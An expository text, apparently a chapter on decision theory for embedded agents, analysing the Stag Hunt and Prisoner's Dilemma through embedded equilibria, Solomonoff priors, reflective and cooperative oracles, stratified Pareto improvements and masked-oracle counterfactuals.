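The convergence theorem concerns an infinitely repeated game with known payoffs and observable actions. It assumes that each agent's prior has a grain of truth and gives positive probability to every possible history, including those in which the agent acts differently. Under these assumptions, for any ε > 0, there is a round after which, with probability above 1 − ε, the agents are in an approximate subjective embedded equilibrium of the rest of the game, where "approximate" means that no event's predicted probability is off by more than ε.

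An embedded equilibrium is the objective version. Its definition includes a dependency distribution, q, which specifies how the other players would act if an agent took an act that it never takes in equilibrium. The paper suggests that a designer or a natural process might fix q, for instance by requiring all the agents to share the same parameters. For a single Stag Hunt, the definition gives these results:

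| Outcome | Payoffs | Is it an embedded equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Both hunt stag | 4, 4 | Yes for any q, because Hare pays 3 regardless |
| Both hunt hare | 3, 3 | Only if s is 3/4 or less for both players under q |
| Each hunts stag with probability 3/4 | 3, 3 on average | Yes for any q, because both acts already occur |
| One hunts stag alone | 0, 3 | Never |

If q requires the hunters to match each other, both hunting hare is no longer an equilibrium. The mixed equilibrium is still an equilibrium, because the definition uses q only for acts that have probability zero.

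Every embedded equilibrium is also a subjective equilibrium, but some subjective equilibria produce behaviour that no embedded equilibrium can. The paper proves that agents in repeated games converge towards embedded equilibria if they all start with the same beliefs.

One defence of evidential reasoning is that these agents are part of the world they model. Causal decision theory treats an act as an intervention from outside the system. According to this argument, that is right for an agent that really is outside, but for an agent inside the system the intervention is artificial and discards evidence the agent has. A causal theorist may not accept that better prediction settles how to choose, and can agree that Alice's choice is evidence about Bob while denying that she should count it in favour of Stag.

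Behaviour alone may not show whether an agent reasons causally or evidentially. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes a causal agent that gives high probability to an environment that copies its action, and learns to cooperate in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma just as the evidential agent does. It falsely believes that cooperating causes its partner to cooperate. In the Stag Hunt, the same mistake would lead a causal agent to hunt stag with its copy.

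### Learning that the partner is a copy

Every game the paper analyzes is a Prisoner's Dilemma. In the most useful one, two identical agents play repeatedly without knowing that they are identical, and each cares only about the current round. Each starts by assigning probability α to the other being a copy, and otherwise expects the other's policy to be an independent draw from the same prior. If α is high enough, they defect for some time and then cooperate forever, but if α is low, they defect forever.

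We can put two short-sighted hunters in the same position. Suppose they have both hunted hare for k days, and let m be the prior probability that a randomly drawn policy would have done so. A copy was certain to do what Alice did, while a stranger had only probability m of matching her. The probability that Bob is a copy has therefore risen to

c = α / (α + (1 − α)m).

For example, suppose that half the strangers (by prior weight) hunt hare for as long as their partner does. Suppose also that each day, half of the others who have not yet hunted stag start to do so. A stranger then hunts stag on the first day with probability 1/4. After one day of hare, m is 3/4, and a stranger hunts stag on the second day with probability 1/6.

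| Starting α | Day | Probability that Bob is a copy | s | Expected payoff from Stag | Both hunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 2.95 | Hare |
| 0.65 | 2 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 3.04 | Stag |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.63 | 2.5 | Hare |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 2.57 | Hare |
| 0.5 | Much later | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.67 | Hare |

Hunters who start with a probability of 0.65 that the other is a copy both hunt hare on the first day, and the match raises that probability just enough for them to try the stag. After they hunt stag together once, the probability rises to about 0.94, and they hunt stag from then on.

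The hunters who start at 0.5 are also copies, but they never hunt stag, so they never find out whether the other player is a copy or a stranger who always hunts hare. Because both possibilities fit the history equally well, their confidence that they are copies can't pass 2/3, though it keeps rising. The hunters share a prior, so the theorem about embedded equilibria applies to them too. Even the objective version therefore doesn't guarantee that real copies will hunt stag together.

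With these assumptions, the hunters can reach Stag only if α is above 0.6. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the same prior over strangers would lead to cooperation for any α above 1/3. The difference again comes from the greater risk of hunting stag alone.

### Whether simple worlds contain similar agents

The outcome depends on α, so it matters whether α can be set in a principled way. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* appeals to Occam's razor, in the form of the Solomonoff prior, which gives a universe a weight of 2^(−K), where K is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Two identical agents can be described by writing out only one of them, so the paper concludes that a universe with two copies needs about half as many bits as one with two different agents of similar complexity, and that this favours a large α.

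If Alice's program takes 100 bits, a universe with a copy of her has about 2¹⁰⁰ times the weight of a universe with one particular stranger whose program is also 100 bits long. But there could be as many as 2¹⁰⁰ such strangers, and the combined weight of their universes may be comparable to that of the copy's. The remaining difference in weight depends roughly on how many bits it takes to specify "another copy" rather than "a new agent" in the chosen programming language. A universe in which Bob runs Alice's program and does the opposite also takes only a few more bits to specify than one in which he copies her.

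The theorem is more cautious than the slogan. Whatever the programming language and encoding, the Solomonoff prior always links the agent's policy to its environment, and the link can be made arbitrarily strong by choosing suitable pairs of policy and environment. The proof uses pairs that share a long piece of code, so that describing the policy and environment together takes far fewer bits than describing them separately. Another theorem extends this result to many kinds of programs built from shared subroutines.

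These results show that an agent with this prior can't treat its own policy as irrelevant to the rest of the world, but they don't show that s is above 3/4 for any particular partner. The paper notes that a prior could link agents to dissimilar policies, and that a strong link doesn't guarantee better predictions. It also proves that the linked prior predicts at least as well on average as its unlinked counterpart, but this average uses the linked prior's own weights, so the proof doesn't show whether the prior suits the agent's actual world.

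To build agents that can have these beliefs about each other, the paper uses reflective oracles and a new alternative, the reflective universal inductor. This is a predictor that covers all programs able to consult its own predictions. It avoids one arbitrary feature of extended reflective oracles, which must assign some output to programs that never finish. However, all agents using it must share one prior and can only approximate unlimited planning. Both constructions require the agents to use the same oracle, which the paper lists as a limitation.

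### How hunting hare survives

The hunters who started at α = 0.5 were short-sighted. With a discount factor of 0.9, as in the earlier repeated hunt, catching the stag together from today on would gain each of them 10, and a failed trial would cost 3. Hunting stag is then worthwhile when

10s > 3(1 − s), or s > 3/13,

which is about 0.23. Those hunters, with s at 0.63 or more, would hunt stag from the first day if they were this patient.

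Patience doesn't help if s is low enough. Suppose Alice gives probability 0.9 to both hunting hare in today's hunt, 0.08 to hunting stag alone and 0.02 to hunting it with Bob. Given that she hunts stag, her probability that Bob does too is 0.02/0.10 = 0.2. So she hunts hare, and Bob hunts hare too if his beliefs mirror hers. Both gave this outcome high probability, and neither sees anything that contradicts their belief about what would have happened if they had hunted stag.

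That belief could be quite wrong. If Alice and Bob are copies, the true value of s is 1, at least on the view that changing one program changes both. Alice might still reason that someone who hunts stag is probably a reckless type whose partners stay away. Her evidential reasoning makes this worse, because she takes any departure from her usual policy as a sign that she lives in a universe with low rewards, a trap that *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* warns about.

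The problem is worse when the agents must also learn the payoffs. The paper proves that in any such environment, any set of deterministic policies can be a subjective embedded equilibrium if the agents have suitable beliefs. For example, Alice could hunt stag alone forever and get nothing while Bob hunts hare, because she believes that hunting hare would be even worse for her. Dogmatic priors trapped ordinary Bayesian players in Matching Pennies in the same way, so evidential reasoning is not the source of the problem.

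Looking a fixed number of steps ahead doesn't guarantee an escape either. Catt and colleagues conjectured that Self-AIXI would come to act like a full planner with any reasonable set of hypotheses. The paper disproves this with a Solomonoff prior that makes such an agent settle on a policy that is suboptimal by its own beliefs, even though it has a grain of truth.

The authors suggest adapting Thompson sampling to these agents, but they leave this for future work and note that random exploration can be unsafe.

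## Building the choice of equilibrium into the agent or the oracle

The hunters who stayed at Hare each expected the other to hunt hare, which made hunting hare the sensible response. A more direct way to avoid this outcome is to write a preference for better outcomes into the agent's program or into the definition of the agents' shared oracle. Either method can lead two hunters to (Stag, Stag). But an agent with this preference has to risk hunting stag alone, and building the preference into the oracle requires a rule about whose interests count.

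### An agent that looks for joint improvements

A locally Pareto agent asks a reflective oracle for two strategies, its own and the other player's, each to within a tiny margin δ. It then checks whether both players would gain if they shifted slightly towards some pair of acts, such as both cooperating. If they would, it plays its reported strategy with probability 1 − ε and its act from that pair with probability ε, where ε is small but much larger than δ. Otherwise, it plays its reported strategy.

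The oracle has to be accurate about the agent's own behaviour. If a small joint shift away from the reported strategy would help both players, the agent departs from that strategy by more than the margin, and the report is wrong. The oracle can therefore report only strategies from which no such shift exists.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with Skyrms's payoffs, let x and y be Alice's and Bob's probabilities of cooperating. Alice's expected payoff is 1 − x + 2y. If both players raise their probability by a small amount t, she loses t from her own change and gains 2t from Bob's, so she is t better off, and so is Bob. They can keep making such changes until one of them is certain to cooperate. The outcome is then efficient, because neither can gain unless the other loses, but it may still be very unequal.

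The agent is also easy to exploit. If Bob always defects, a joint shift towards cooperation would still help both players, even though Bob will never do his part. The only accurate report then has Alice cooperating for certain and getting 0. A safer version defects whenever its expected payoff is below the 1 it can guarantee by defecting. Two copies still reach an efficient outcome, and neither gets less than 1. An agent can also demand more than its guaranteed payoff, but two agents that both demand too much may defect against each other.

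### Why the agent can stay at Hare

In the Stag Hunt, let x and y be the probabilities that Alice and Bob hunt stag. Alice expects 4xy + 3(1 − x). If both hunters raise their probability by t, her expected payoff changes by approximately

(4y − 3)t + 4xt = (4(x + y) − 3)t,

and Bob's changes by the same amount. The shift helps them both only if x + y is above 3/4. Letting the hunters shift by different amounts doesn't relax the condition, because below that line no combination of small increases helps both.

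At (Hare, Hare) the sum is 0, so a small shift lowers each hunter's payoff by about 3t. The locally Pareto agent finds no improvement there and stays, even though jumping to (Stag, Stag) would give each hunter 1 more.

Two of these agents can also stay where each hunts stag with probability 3/8. Their probabilities then sum to exactly 3/4, and shifting both by the same small amount has almost no effect on either hunter's expected payoff. Each expects only 2.44, half the total that copies got from the locally optimal policy of 3/8. Adding a payoff floor of 3 rules out this outcome, because both hunters would switch to hare. It doesn't rule out (Hare, Hare), where both get exactly 3.

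### The price of pushing towards Stag

A modified agent can cross the gap by raising its probability of Stag even when this lowers its own payoff. If two copies are both willing to go slightly above 3/8, their probabilities add up to more than 3/4, and small joint improvements then lead to (Stag, Stag). A locally Pareto partner at Hare has zero probability of Stag, so to move this partner, an agent must be willing to raise its own probability to 3/4.

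If Bob always hunts hare, pushing towards Stag fails. An agent that stops at a 3/4 probability of hunting stag catches a hare only a quarter of the time, for an expected payoff of 3/4. One that stops at 3/8 expects 1.875. Neither can guarantee a payoff of at least 3, because pushing towards Stag means accepting less than that at first.

Whether the risk is worth taking depends on the probability r that Bob will respond by hunting stag, if he otherwise always hunts hare. The agent willing to go to 3/4 does better than a hare hunter when

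4r + 0.75(1 − r) > 3,

or r > 9/13, about 0.69. For the agent that stops near 3/8, the threshold is 9/17, about 0.53. Both are lower than the 3/4 needed for hunting stag outright, because an agent that holds back still catches some hares when its partner doesn't respond. The cautious agent, however, can rely on fewer kinds of partner to respond.

### Shared randomness

The gap exists because each hunter randomises separately. If both saw the same random signal before acting, they could pick a set of signals with total probability ε, hunt stag together on those signals, and hunt hare otherwise. Each would then expect a payoff of 3 + ε. If each hunted stag separately with probability ε, the expected payoff would be 3 − 3ε + 4ε². At ε = 0.01, that is 3.01 with the shared signal and about 2.97 without it. A shared signal therefore lets the hunters improve slightly even on (Hare, Hare).

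A globally Pareto agent asks the oracle for the joint distribution of both players' acts and the signal. If that distribution is inefficient, the agent changes its act on a small set of signals, towards an efficient outcome. Every report of an inefficient outcome is then inaccurate, so two of these agents must hunt stag together.

Against a constant hare hunter, the same reasoning makes the agent hunt stag every time and get 0. A floor on expected payoff is a natural safeguard, but it brings back the risk that both players fall back on hunting hare. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the players' expected payoffs always add up to at least 2, so they can't both be below a floor of 1. In the Stag Hunt, both players can be below a floor of 3, for example when each hunts stag with probability 3/8, so the proof used to protect copies in the Prisoner's Dilemma no longer applies.

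### Choosing among accurate oracles

*Cooperative Oracles* (Garrabrant 2017) puts the preference into the oracle instead. Garrabrant developed the proposal with Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nisan Stiennon. It selects, from the many reflective oracles that exist, one that is roughly Pareto optimal for the programs that use it. Each program comes with a utility function, which might be written as a comment in its source code. The oracle must still give accurate answers, so the preference matters only when several sets of answers are accurate.

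Each player has a response rule, which takes everyone's strategies and returns the strategies that this player would accept in reply. The replies must form a non-empty convex set and satisfy the same condition on limits as in the existence proof for reflective oracles. The equilibrium set contains every outcome in which each player's strategy is among their own accepted replies, and Kakutani's theorem guarantees that there is at least one. To find a Pareto optimum within this set, one can keep the outcomes that are best for the first player, then choose among those by the second player's payoff, and so on.

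The equilibrium set depends on the players' rules. If each player in the Prisoner's Dilemma matches the other's probability of cooperating, every shared probability is in the set, and both do best when they are certain to cooperate. If both play best replies, the set contains only mutual defection, so the oracle has no other equilibrium to choose.

For two best-response hunters, the set contains the three Nash equilibria, which give each player payoffs of 4, 3 and 3. Only (Stag, Stag) is Pareto optimal. Choosing it is like an agent choosing its best self-confirming belief, except that here the choice depends on both players' payoffs.

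### Leaving out the spectators

One oracle has to serve every program, which creates a difficulty for ordinary Pareto optimality. Suppose a jailer has no influence on two prisoners, and his utility is minus the sum of theirs. Any change that helps both prisoners hurts him, so every outcome is Pareto optimal. For every program with a utility function, there is another with the opposite one, so every outcome is Pareto optimal in every game. In the Stag Hunt, for example, a spectator who disliked stag hunting would make (Hare, Hare) Pareto optimal.

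The solution in *Cooperative Oracles* is to keep track of who depends on whom. In the oracle version, a player depends on another if its program calls the oracle about the other's program, either to choose an act or to compute its utility. Dependence also passes along chains, so if Alice depends on Bob and Bob depends on Carol, Alice depends on Carol. A change is a stratified Pareto improvement for Alice if it meets three conditions:

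- Alice is better off.
- Nobody on whom Alice depends is worse off.
- Players who do not depend on Alice act as before.

The jailer depends on the prisoners but they don't depend on him, so a change that helps both prisoners can count as an improvement even though he loses. He can't block it with an improvement of his own, because that would require the prisoners to act differently, which the third condition forbids. The condition also prevents a better outcome in one game from making players worse off in an unrelated game that uses the same oracle.

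With finitely many players, there is always an outcome that leaves no stratified improvement for anyone. The proof starts by choosing a Pareto optimum for a group of players who depend only on each other. It then holds their strategies fixed and moves on to players who depend on them.

*Cooperative Oracles* gives an example in which every outcome leaves room for improvement. There is one player for every integer, so the chain has no starting point. Each player wants to play 1 with as high a probability as possible, but must use half the previous player's probability unless that probability is 0, in which case any probability is allowed. If some player is the first with a positive probability, the player before could do better by raising theirs from 0 to 1. If every player has probability 0, any one of them could do the same. The definition therefore has to allow limits of optimal outcomes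 as well. The outcome where everyone has probability 0 is such a limit, because the first player with a positive probability can be as far back in the chain as one likes.

With this allowance, an existence theorem guarantees a reflective oracle that is at least almost optimal for every player. It is exactly optimal for players in finite games whose dependence doesn't go back forever, such as two hunters who consult the oracle only about each other. The theorem's announcement gave only a proof sketch because the full proof was long.

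### The jump at 3/4

A second theorem connects these oracles to ordinary games with finitely many players, each with finitely many acts. The players must always halt, consult the oracle only about each other, and have continuous strategies, so that a small change in another player's probabilities causes only a small change in the reply. Under these conditions, for every outcome in the equilibrium set, some reflective oracle leads the players to play it. A corollary is that for every Pareto-optimal outcome in the set, one of these oracles is cooperative.

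Best-response hunters do not satisfy this condition, because their reply jumps from Hare to Stag at 3/4. One could replace the jump with a steep ramp, so that a hunter's probability of playing Stag rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the other hunter's rises from 0.74 to 0.76. The two pure equilibria would remain, and the mixed one would move to about 0.755. But these hunters would no longer play exact best replies within that range.

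*Strategy nonconvexity induced by a choice of potential oracles* (2018) calls the continuity condition the most unrealistic of the theorem's assumptions, and explains why it can't simply be dropped. The natural alternative is to let the oracle's freedom to randomise at a threshold supply the missing replies. The post gives a player for whom this fails. Its opponent tosses a fair coin, and the player asks the oracle whether heads has a probability above 1/2. If the answer is 0, it plays move 3. If the answer is 1, it asks again and plays move 1 or move 2 according to the second answer. Suppose the oracle answers 1 with probability t each time. The three moves then have probabilities

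t², t(1 − t) and 1 − t.

At t = 1 the player always plays move 1. At t = 1/2 the probabilities are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. The strategy halfway between these two has probabilities 5/8, 1/8 and 1/4, and no value of t produces it. The strategies available through the choice of oracle therefore don't form the convex set that Kakutani's theorem requires.

The best-response hunter asks the oracle only one question. If the oracle answers 1 with probability t, the hunter hunts stag with probability t, so every mixture is available. The 2015 theorem about one-call agents covers exactly this case and does not require continuity. It shows that for each of the three equilibria, some reflective oracle leads the hunters to it.

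That fills the gap for the equilibria, but we still have to show that a cooperative oracle must choose Stag. Suppose one led the hunters to (Hare, Hare). We can build a second oracle that keeps the first one's answers about all the programs that don't depend on the hunters, but answers the hunters' own calls in the way that leads to Stag. These answers are accurate together, because none of the ones we kept concerns a program that consults the oracle about the hunters. The 2015 existence proof then lets us complete the second oracle with accurate answers to everything else. Each hunter now gets 4 instead of 3, and players who don't depend on the hunters act as before. This is a stratified improvement on the first oracle, so the first oracle wasn't cooperative. The same argument rules out the mixed equilibrium.

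This result also means that Alice and Bob will both hunt stag even if they have different cooperative oracles, because both oracles predict Stag. Coordination isn't guaranteed in a game where both want to spend the evening together but Alice prefers a film and Bob a board game. Watching the film together and playing the board game together are both Pareto optimal, and different cooperative oracles can select different outcomes.

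### Small errors do not rule out Hare

Game theorists also use trembling-hand perfection to discard equilibria. It requires an equilibrium to survive when every player has a tiny chance of choosing the wrong act. A reflective oracle can meet a similar requirement. We can construct such an oracle by adding a little noise to the answers that programs receive, finding a reflective oracle for the noisy programs, and taking the limit as the noise goes to zero.

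Suppose each hunter does the opposite of what they intend with probability η, which is below 1/2. If Bob intends to hunt stag, he does so with probability 1 − η, and Stag remains Alice's best reply as long as η is below 1/4. If he intends to hunt hare, he hunts stag with probability η, which is below the 3/4 threshold, so Hare remains her best reply. Both pure equilibria therefore remain when η is below 1/4. The mixed one does too, if the hunters adjust their intentions so that each still hunts stag with probability 3/4. If η is between 1/4 and 1/2, intending Stag is no longer an equilibrium, but intending Hare still is.

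The refinement would help if hunting stag carried no risk. Suppose a lone stag hunter got 3 instead of 0. Hunting hare together would still be a Nash equilibrium, but any chance that Bob hunted stag by mistake would make Stag better for Alice. With the usual payoffs, Alice would lose 3 by hunting stag alone, so Hare remains her better choice when Bob's chance of error is small, and (Hare, Hare) survives the refinement.

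### Whether the choice comes from outside

A cooperative oracle gives the hunters the better equilibrium because it is defined to do so. In the discussion under *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium*, the post's author described losing enthusiasm for reflective oracles for this reason. The author wrote that the oracle needs a "will of its own" that pulls players towards efficient outcomes to achieve anything better than mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma. That made the oracle another solution imposed on games from the top down.

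A commenter replied that the oracle could work with ordinary expected utility maximisers. These agents would still play Nash equilibria, so they would defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but the equilibria would be close to the best available. The commenter saw this as a way to extend UDT 1.1's equilibrium selection to players with different utility functions.

The reply answers the part of the objection about the players' conduct. In the Stag Hunt, no hunter has to act against their own interests, and the oracle gives no false answers. Every reflective oracle also selects one of the three equilibria, so an arbitrary oracle imposes an equilibrium just as much as a cooperative one does. But the reply doesn't explain why two real agents' expectations would match a cooperative oracle. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* observes that in most accounts of how agents reach an equilibrium,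 they learn it through real or imagined repetition. The definition of a cooperative oracle includes no such process.

*Distributed Cooperation* describes a procedure that comes closer to letting the players choose for themselves. It divides the possible strategy combinations into small cells. Each player ranks the cells by their own payoff at each cell's centre, breaking ties in favour of the others. A random draw then assigns each player some of the cells already ruled out, which that player must keep out. The players revise their response rules to do this, and may also rule out the remaining cells they rank lowest. Rounds continue until one cell is left. If another cell were better for someone and worse for nobody, every player would have ranked it above the final cell, so nobody would have ruled it out first. The post proves that the procedure can't get stuck with two or more cells.

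In the Stag Hunt, if each cell spans less than 1/2 in each hunter's probability of Stag, both hunters rank the cell at (Stag, Stag) highest, so both keep it and rule out every other cell.

A comment under the post pointed out that, in games with more conflict, the procedure can miss a large improvement near a cell's edge because it evaluates only the centre. For example, it might settle on payoffs of 2, 2 and 3 for three players when payoffs of 100, 100 and 3 were possible, because the third player's payoff at the centre of the better cell was 2.9999999. Using smaller cells doesn't guarantee a fix. The post's author accepted the point and proposed a weaker guarantee, that no outcome would be better for every player by more than a small margin. The flaw doesn't matter in the Stag Hunt, because one corner is best for everybody.

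The procedure still depends on rules that the players must agree on. Ruling out (Hare, Hare) requires at least one hunter to promise not to answer Hare with Hare, which an ordinary best-response player wouldn't do. The players must also accept a common random draw and a common order of moves. The procedure therefore replaces an oracle that selects the outcome with an agreement about how to select it, and hunters who are strangers may have neither.

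### Who counts as a player

One critic objected that the stratified definition was stricter than the ordinary definition of a Pareto improvement, but later withdrew the objection. A stricter definition would count fewer changes as improvements and more outcomes as optimal, the opposite of what the stratified definition was meant to do. The critic had reasoned that the second and third conditions together protect everyone, but they do not protect the jailer, who depends on the prisoners although they do not depend on him.

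A more serious objection, from a commenter under *Cooperative Oracles*, is that the notion of dependence is "too binary". In the commenter's example, the jailer must now give an extra 10⁻¹⁰ units of utility to one prisoner of his choice. The prisoners' payoffs then depend slightly on him, which is enough to make him a full participant, and his opposition again makes every outcome in the equilibrium set optimal. The same change would let a cooperative oracle send two hunters to Hare, because moving to Stag would lower a third party's payoff by 2. The reply was that the objection was correct and the problem had no solution yet.

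Whether a program depends on another also depends on how it is written. A program that asks the oracle about a spectator counts as depending on that spectator even if it ignores the answer, so one unused query in Alice's code could give the jailer influence over her hunt. Garrabrant called this notion of dependence "clunky" and planned a further post on alternatives. A program can sometimes remove a dependence by running the other program itself instead of asking the oracle about it, but players who consult the oracle about each other can't do this because the simulations would never end.

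The argument for (Stag, Stag) thus holds for two hunters whose programs refer only to each other, but most real hunts have bystanders who can affect the hunters at least a little.

### Which agents to pair with the oracle

Even a perfect definition of dependence would not settle what the players should do. Two simple rules give different results in the two games. In this table, the worst case is the lowest payoff possible under any ordinary reflective oracle.

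| Game | Rule both players follow | Probabilities of Stag, or of cooperating, in the equilibrium set | Worst case for each player | Payoff to each with a cooperative oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | Best reply | 0, 3/4 or 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Stag Hunt | Match the other's probability | Any common value | 2.44 | 4 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Best reply | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Match the other's probability | Any common value | 1 | 2 |

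Matching makes cooperation possible in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it makes the hunters more dependent on getting a good oracle. It is also fragile, because if Bob always hunts stag with a probability 0.01 lower than Alice's and Alice matches him, the only consistent probability is 0 for both. If Alice instead played her best response, she could hunt stag every time against the same Bob and get 3.96. Best responses therefore suit the Stag Hunt better, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma they lead to mutual defection even when the other player matches.

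Players may also disagree about what is fair. *Cooperative Oracles* considers two prisoners who each think that they should cooperate 90 percent of the time while the other always cooperates. With Skyrms's payoffs, each wants 2.1 and would leave the other 1.8. If both refused every other division, they would have no agreement. Instead, each accepts less on the condition that for every unit by which they fall short of 2.1, the other gets at least 0.1 less than 1.8. The best outcome that satisfies both gives each player u, where

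u = 1.8 − 0.1(2.1 − u),

which is about 1.77. Their disagreement costs each of them 0.23 compared with full cooperation, and neither would gain by letting the other take more. Hunters have nothing comparable to bargain over, since both get the most from the same outcome.

Garrabrant thought the question of how a player should define fairness was wide open. There is no known rule that plays the role for cooperative oracles that best reply plays for Nash equilibrium, and that leads players to good outcomes in every game without making them exploitable. Garrabrant stopped writing the series because a coauthor was preparing a formal paper. When a reader later asked whether the paper had appeared, he said he did not plan to return to the subject and named a colleague who had continued the work.

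## What would happen if the agent chose Stag: counterfactuals for oracle agents

A hunter who takes the hare relies on a belief about what she would have got by hunting stag. The decision theories disagree about what else changes when she supposes that she hunts stag. A causal agent supposes that only her own act changes and holds Bob's fixed. An evidential agent also revises her estimate of Bob's act, to the extent that her own act is evidence about his. An updateless agent supposes that her program returns a different action, which also changes the act of anyone who runs the same program.

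The updateless supposition is the hardest to define precisely. Once Alice's program and the oracle are fixed, how often the program returns Stag is a logical fact, so supposing otherwise means supposing something mathematically false. Soares and Fallenstein call such suppositions counterpossibles in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, and argue that agents embedded in their environments need a decision theory that can handle them.

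### Masking one answer

An oracle agent's act is the oracle's answer to one call. Alice can therefore imagine a masked oracle, which answers her call differently but is otherwise the same. The masked oracle Mask(M, p, r, O) returns 1 with probability r on the call (M, p) and answers every other call as O does.

Let O₁ be the oracle masked to answer 1 to Alice's call (E, 1/2), and O₀ the oracle masked to answer 0. Let W be the world program, which contains both hunters, and let u(O₁) be Alice's expected utility when W runs with O₁. Her comparison program is now

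E returns 1 with probability (u(O₁) − u(O₀) + 1) / 2,

and her act is still O(E, 1/2). The causal agent replaced one player's act. The masked agent replaces one answer, everywhere in the world that a program asks for it.

Suppose Bob is an exact copy of Alice who makes the same oracle call, and the Stag Hunt payoffs are divided by 4 as before. With O₁ both hunt stag and Alice gets 1, while with O₀ both hunt hare and she gets 3/4. E then returns 1 with probability (1 − 3/4 + 1)/2 = 5/8, so every reflective oracle must answer 1.

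For causal agents, E depended on q, the probability that Bob hunts stag, which allowed three equilibria. The mask removes q from the calculation, so no reflective oracle can make the copies choose Hare. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, with Skyrms's payoffs divided by 3, the mask also makes E return 1 with probability (2/3 − 1/3 + 1)/2 = 2/3 instead of 1/3, so the copies cooperate.

The masked agent compares only two policies, always 1 and always 0, which is enough in the Stag Hunt but not in every game between copies. Suppose Omega's two copies, who win $10 if they choose different letters, had no numbers to tell them apart. Under either mask they would choose the same letter and win nothing, so E would return 1 with probability exactly 1/2 and any answer from the oracle would be acceptable. The oracle could make both copies choose A every time, although they would win half the time if they randomised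 independently.

### What the mask misses

Now suppose that Bob's program follows the same rule as Alice's but contains one unused line. He calls the oracle about his own comparison program, E_B, and she calls it about E_A, so masking her call doesn't affect his. E_A therefore returns 1 with probability q/2 + 1/8, as it did for a causal agent. With the threshold back at 3/4, all three equilibria exist again.

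In each of those equilibria, both hunters play Stag with the same probability, so E_A and E_B return 1 equally often under every reflective oracle. Yet each hunter treats the other's choice as unrelated to its own.

A single step of indirection causes the same problem. Suppose Bob asks the oracle whether Alice's whole program, A, returns Stag with probability above 3/4, then plays Stag if the answer is yes and Hare if it is no. This is a best reply to Alice, and she should be able to get him to play Stag by choosing it herself. But the masked oracle answers Bob's call (A, 3/4) as O would, based on what A does when run with O. In the counterfactual where Alice plays Stag, Bob therefore still acts on a prediction of what she does with the unmasked oracle.

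| Call that determines Bob's act | Value to Alice of Stag | Value to Alice of Hare | Probability that her E returns 1 | Possible probabilities of Stag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same call as Alice's | 1 | 3/4 | 5/8 | 1 |
| A call about his own, differently written program | q | 3/4 | q/2 + 1/8 | 0, 3/4 or 1 |
| A call about Alice's whole program | q | 3/4 | q/2 + 1/8 | 0, 3/4 or 1 |

The agent is just as inconsistent in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor repeats the agent's call, the agent compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and takes only the closed box. If the predictor instead asks about the program that makes the call, taking both boxes appears to add $1,000 whatever the prediction, so the agent takes both.

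These faults arise because a masked oracle is usually not reflective. The mask changes one answer without changing the others that depend on it. In the game between exact copies, O₀ implies that E returns 1 at most half the time, but E actually returns 1 five times in eight. A natural remedy is to replace O₀ with a fully reflective oracle that also answers 0 to Alice's call, but such an oracle may not exist. If a program always returns 1, every reflective oracle must answer that it returns 1 more than half the time. Every reflective oracle must also give this answer about the copies' E, so Alice would have no accurate oracle for calculating the value of hunting hare.

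A partial repair is possible because Fallenstein and colleagues proved that one can fix an oracle's answers to some calls and still find accurate answers to all the rest. Suppose we fix only the answer to Alice's call. If we fix it at 1, her program always returns Stag, the accurate answer to (A, 3/4) is 1, and the Bob who predicts her hunts stag too. If we fix it at 0, he hunts hare. So Alice again compares 1 with 3/4. An ordinary causal Bob would also follow her, since Stag is his best reply to someone certain to hunt stag. But in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a causal partner would defect whichever answer we fixed.

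The theorem doesn't show how Alice can consult this new oracle when her program can call only O. It also doesn't determine which set of answers the oracle gives when several sets are accurate. If she also cared about a second pair of causal hunters, their answers could be Stag in one of her imagined worlds and Hare in the other, for reasons unrelated to her choice.

### Learning from occasional exploration

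Another construction leaves the oracle's answers accurate but, with a small probability ε, replaces the agent's chosen act with a random one, so every act sometimes happens. The agent's prior matches the true frequencies of observations, acts and payoffs. This is circular, because the agent's acts depend on the prior and also affect those frequencies, but a reflective oracle can handle the circularity.

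For example, suppose a coin toss has already determined Bob's act, and Alice's observation reveals both his act and whether an override is coming. She never hunts hare when Bob hunts stag and no override is coming, so if she conditioned on everything she saw in that case, the expected payoff from Hare would be zero divided by zero. She therefore uses the observation to infer Bob's act, discards the information about the override, and then conditions on her own act. Overrides sometimes make her hunt hare when Bob hunts stag, so she can calculate that Hare pays 3.

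Alice doesn't know in advance which observations on ordinary days and on override days indicate the same act by Bob. She adopts the matching with the highest expected payoff under the prior. Her estimate for the act she takes is usually close to the truth, even though she chooses the most optimistic matching. If payoffs lie between 0 and u_max, the error on an ordinary day is below 4 · u_max · √ε with probability at least 1 − √ε. With ε at 1 in 10,000 and a highest payoff of 4, the error is below 0.16 at least 99 percent of the time. This bound rules out a matching whose expected payoff is much higher than the payoff she gets. As overrides become rarer, her average payoff approaches 3.5, which is what she would get by always matching Bob's act.

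The construction assumes that the hidden state, here Bob's act, doesn't depend on what Alice does. If Bob is her copy, what she learns about Stag depends on how the overrides work. Suppose both hunt hare, and separate overrides give each of them a random act 2 percent of the time. When an override makes Alice hunt stag, Bob hunts stag too only 1 percent of the time, so she learns that Stag has an expected payoff of 0.04. If a shared override always gave both the same act, she would learn that the expected payoff is 4. Both figures are accurate for the experiments that produced them, but neither experiment shows which figure to use when Alice chooses deliberately.

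Exploration would be even more misleading if Bob could recognise an override and didn't hunt stag on those days. Alice would conclude that Stag yields nothing, even if he would have joined her whenever she chose it deliberately.

The need to link the copies' randomness also came up in an earlier discussion of agents that search for proofs, in the comments on Vladimir Slepnev's post *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011). A commenter suggested giving the agent a very low probability of acting at random. The reply was that copies would need correlated random variables, which is not very realistic in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma.

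### Proofs about acts the agent does not take

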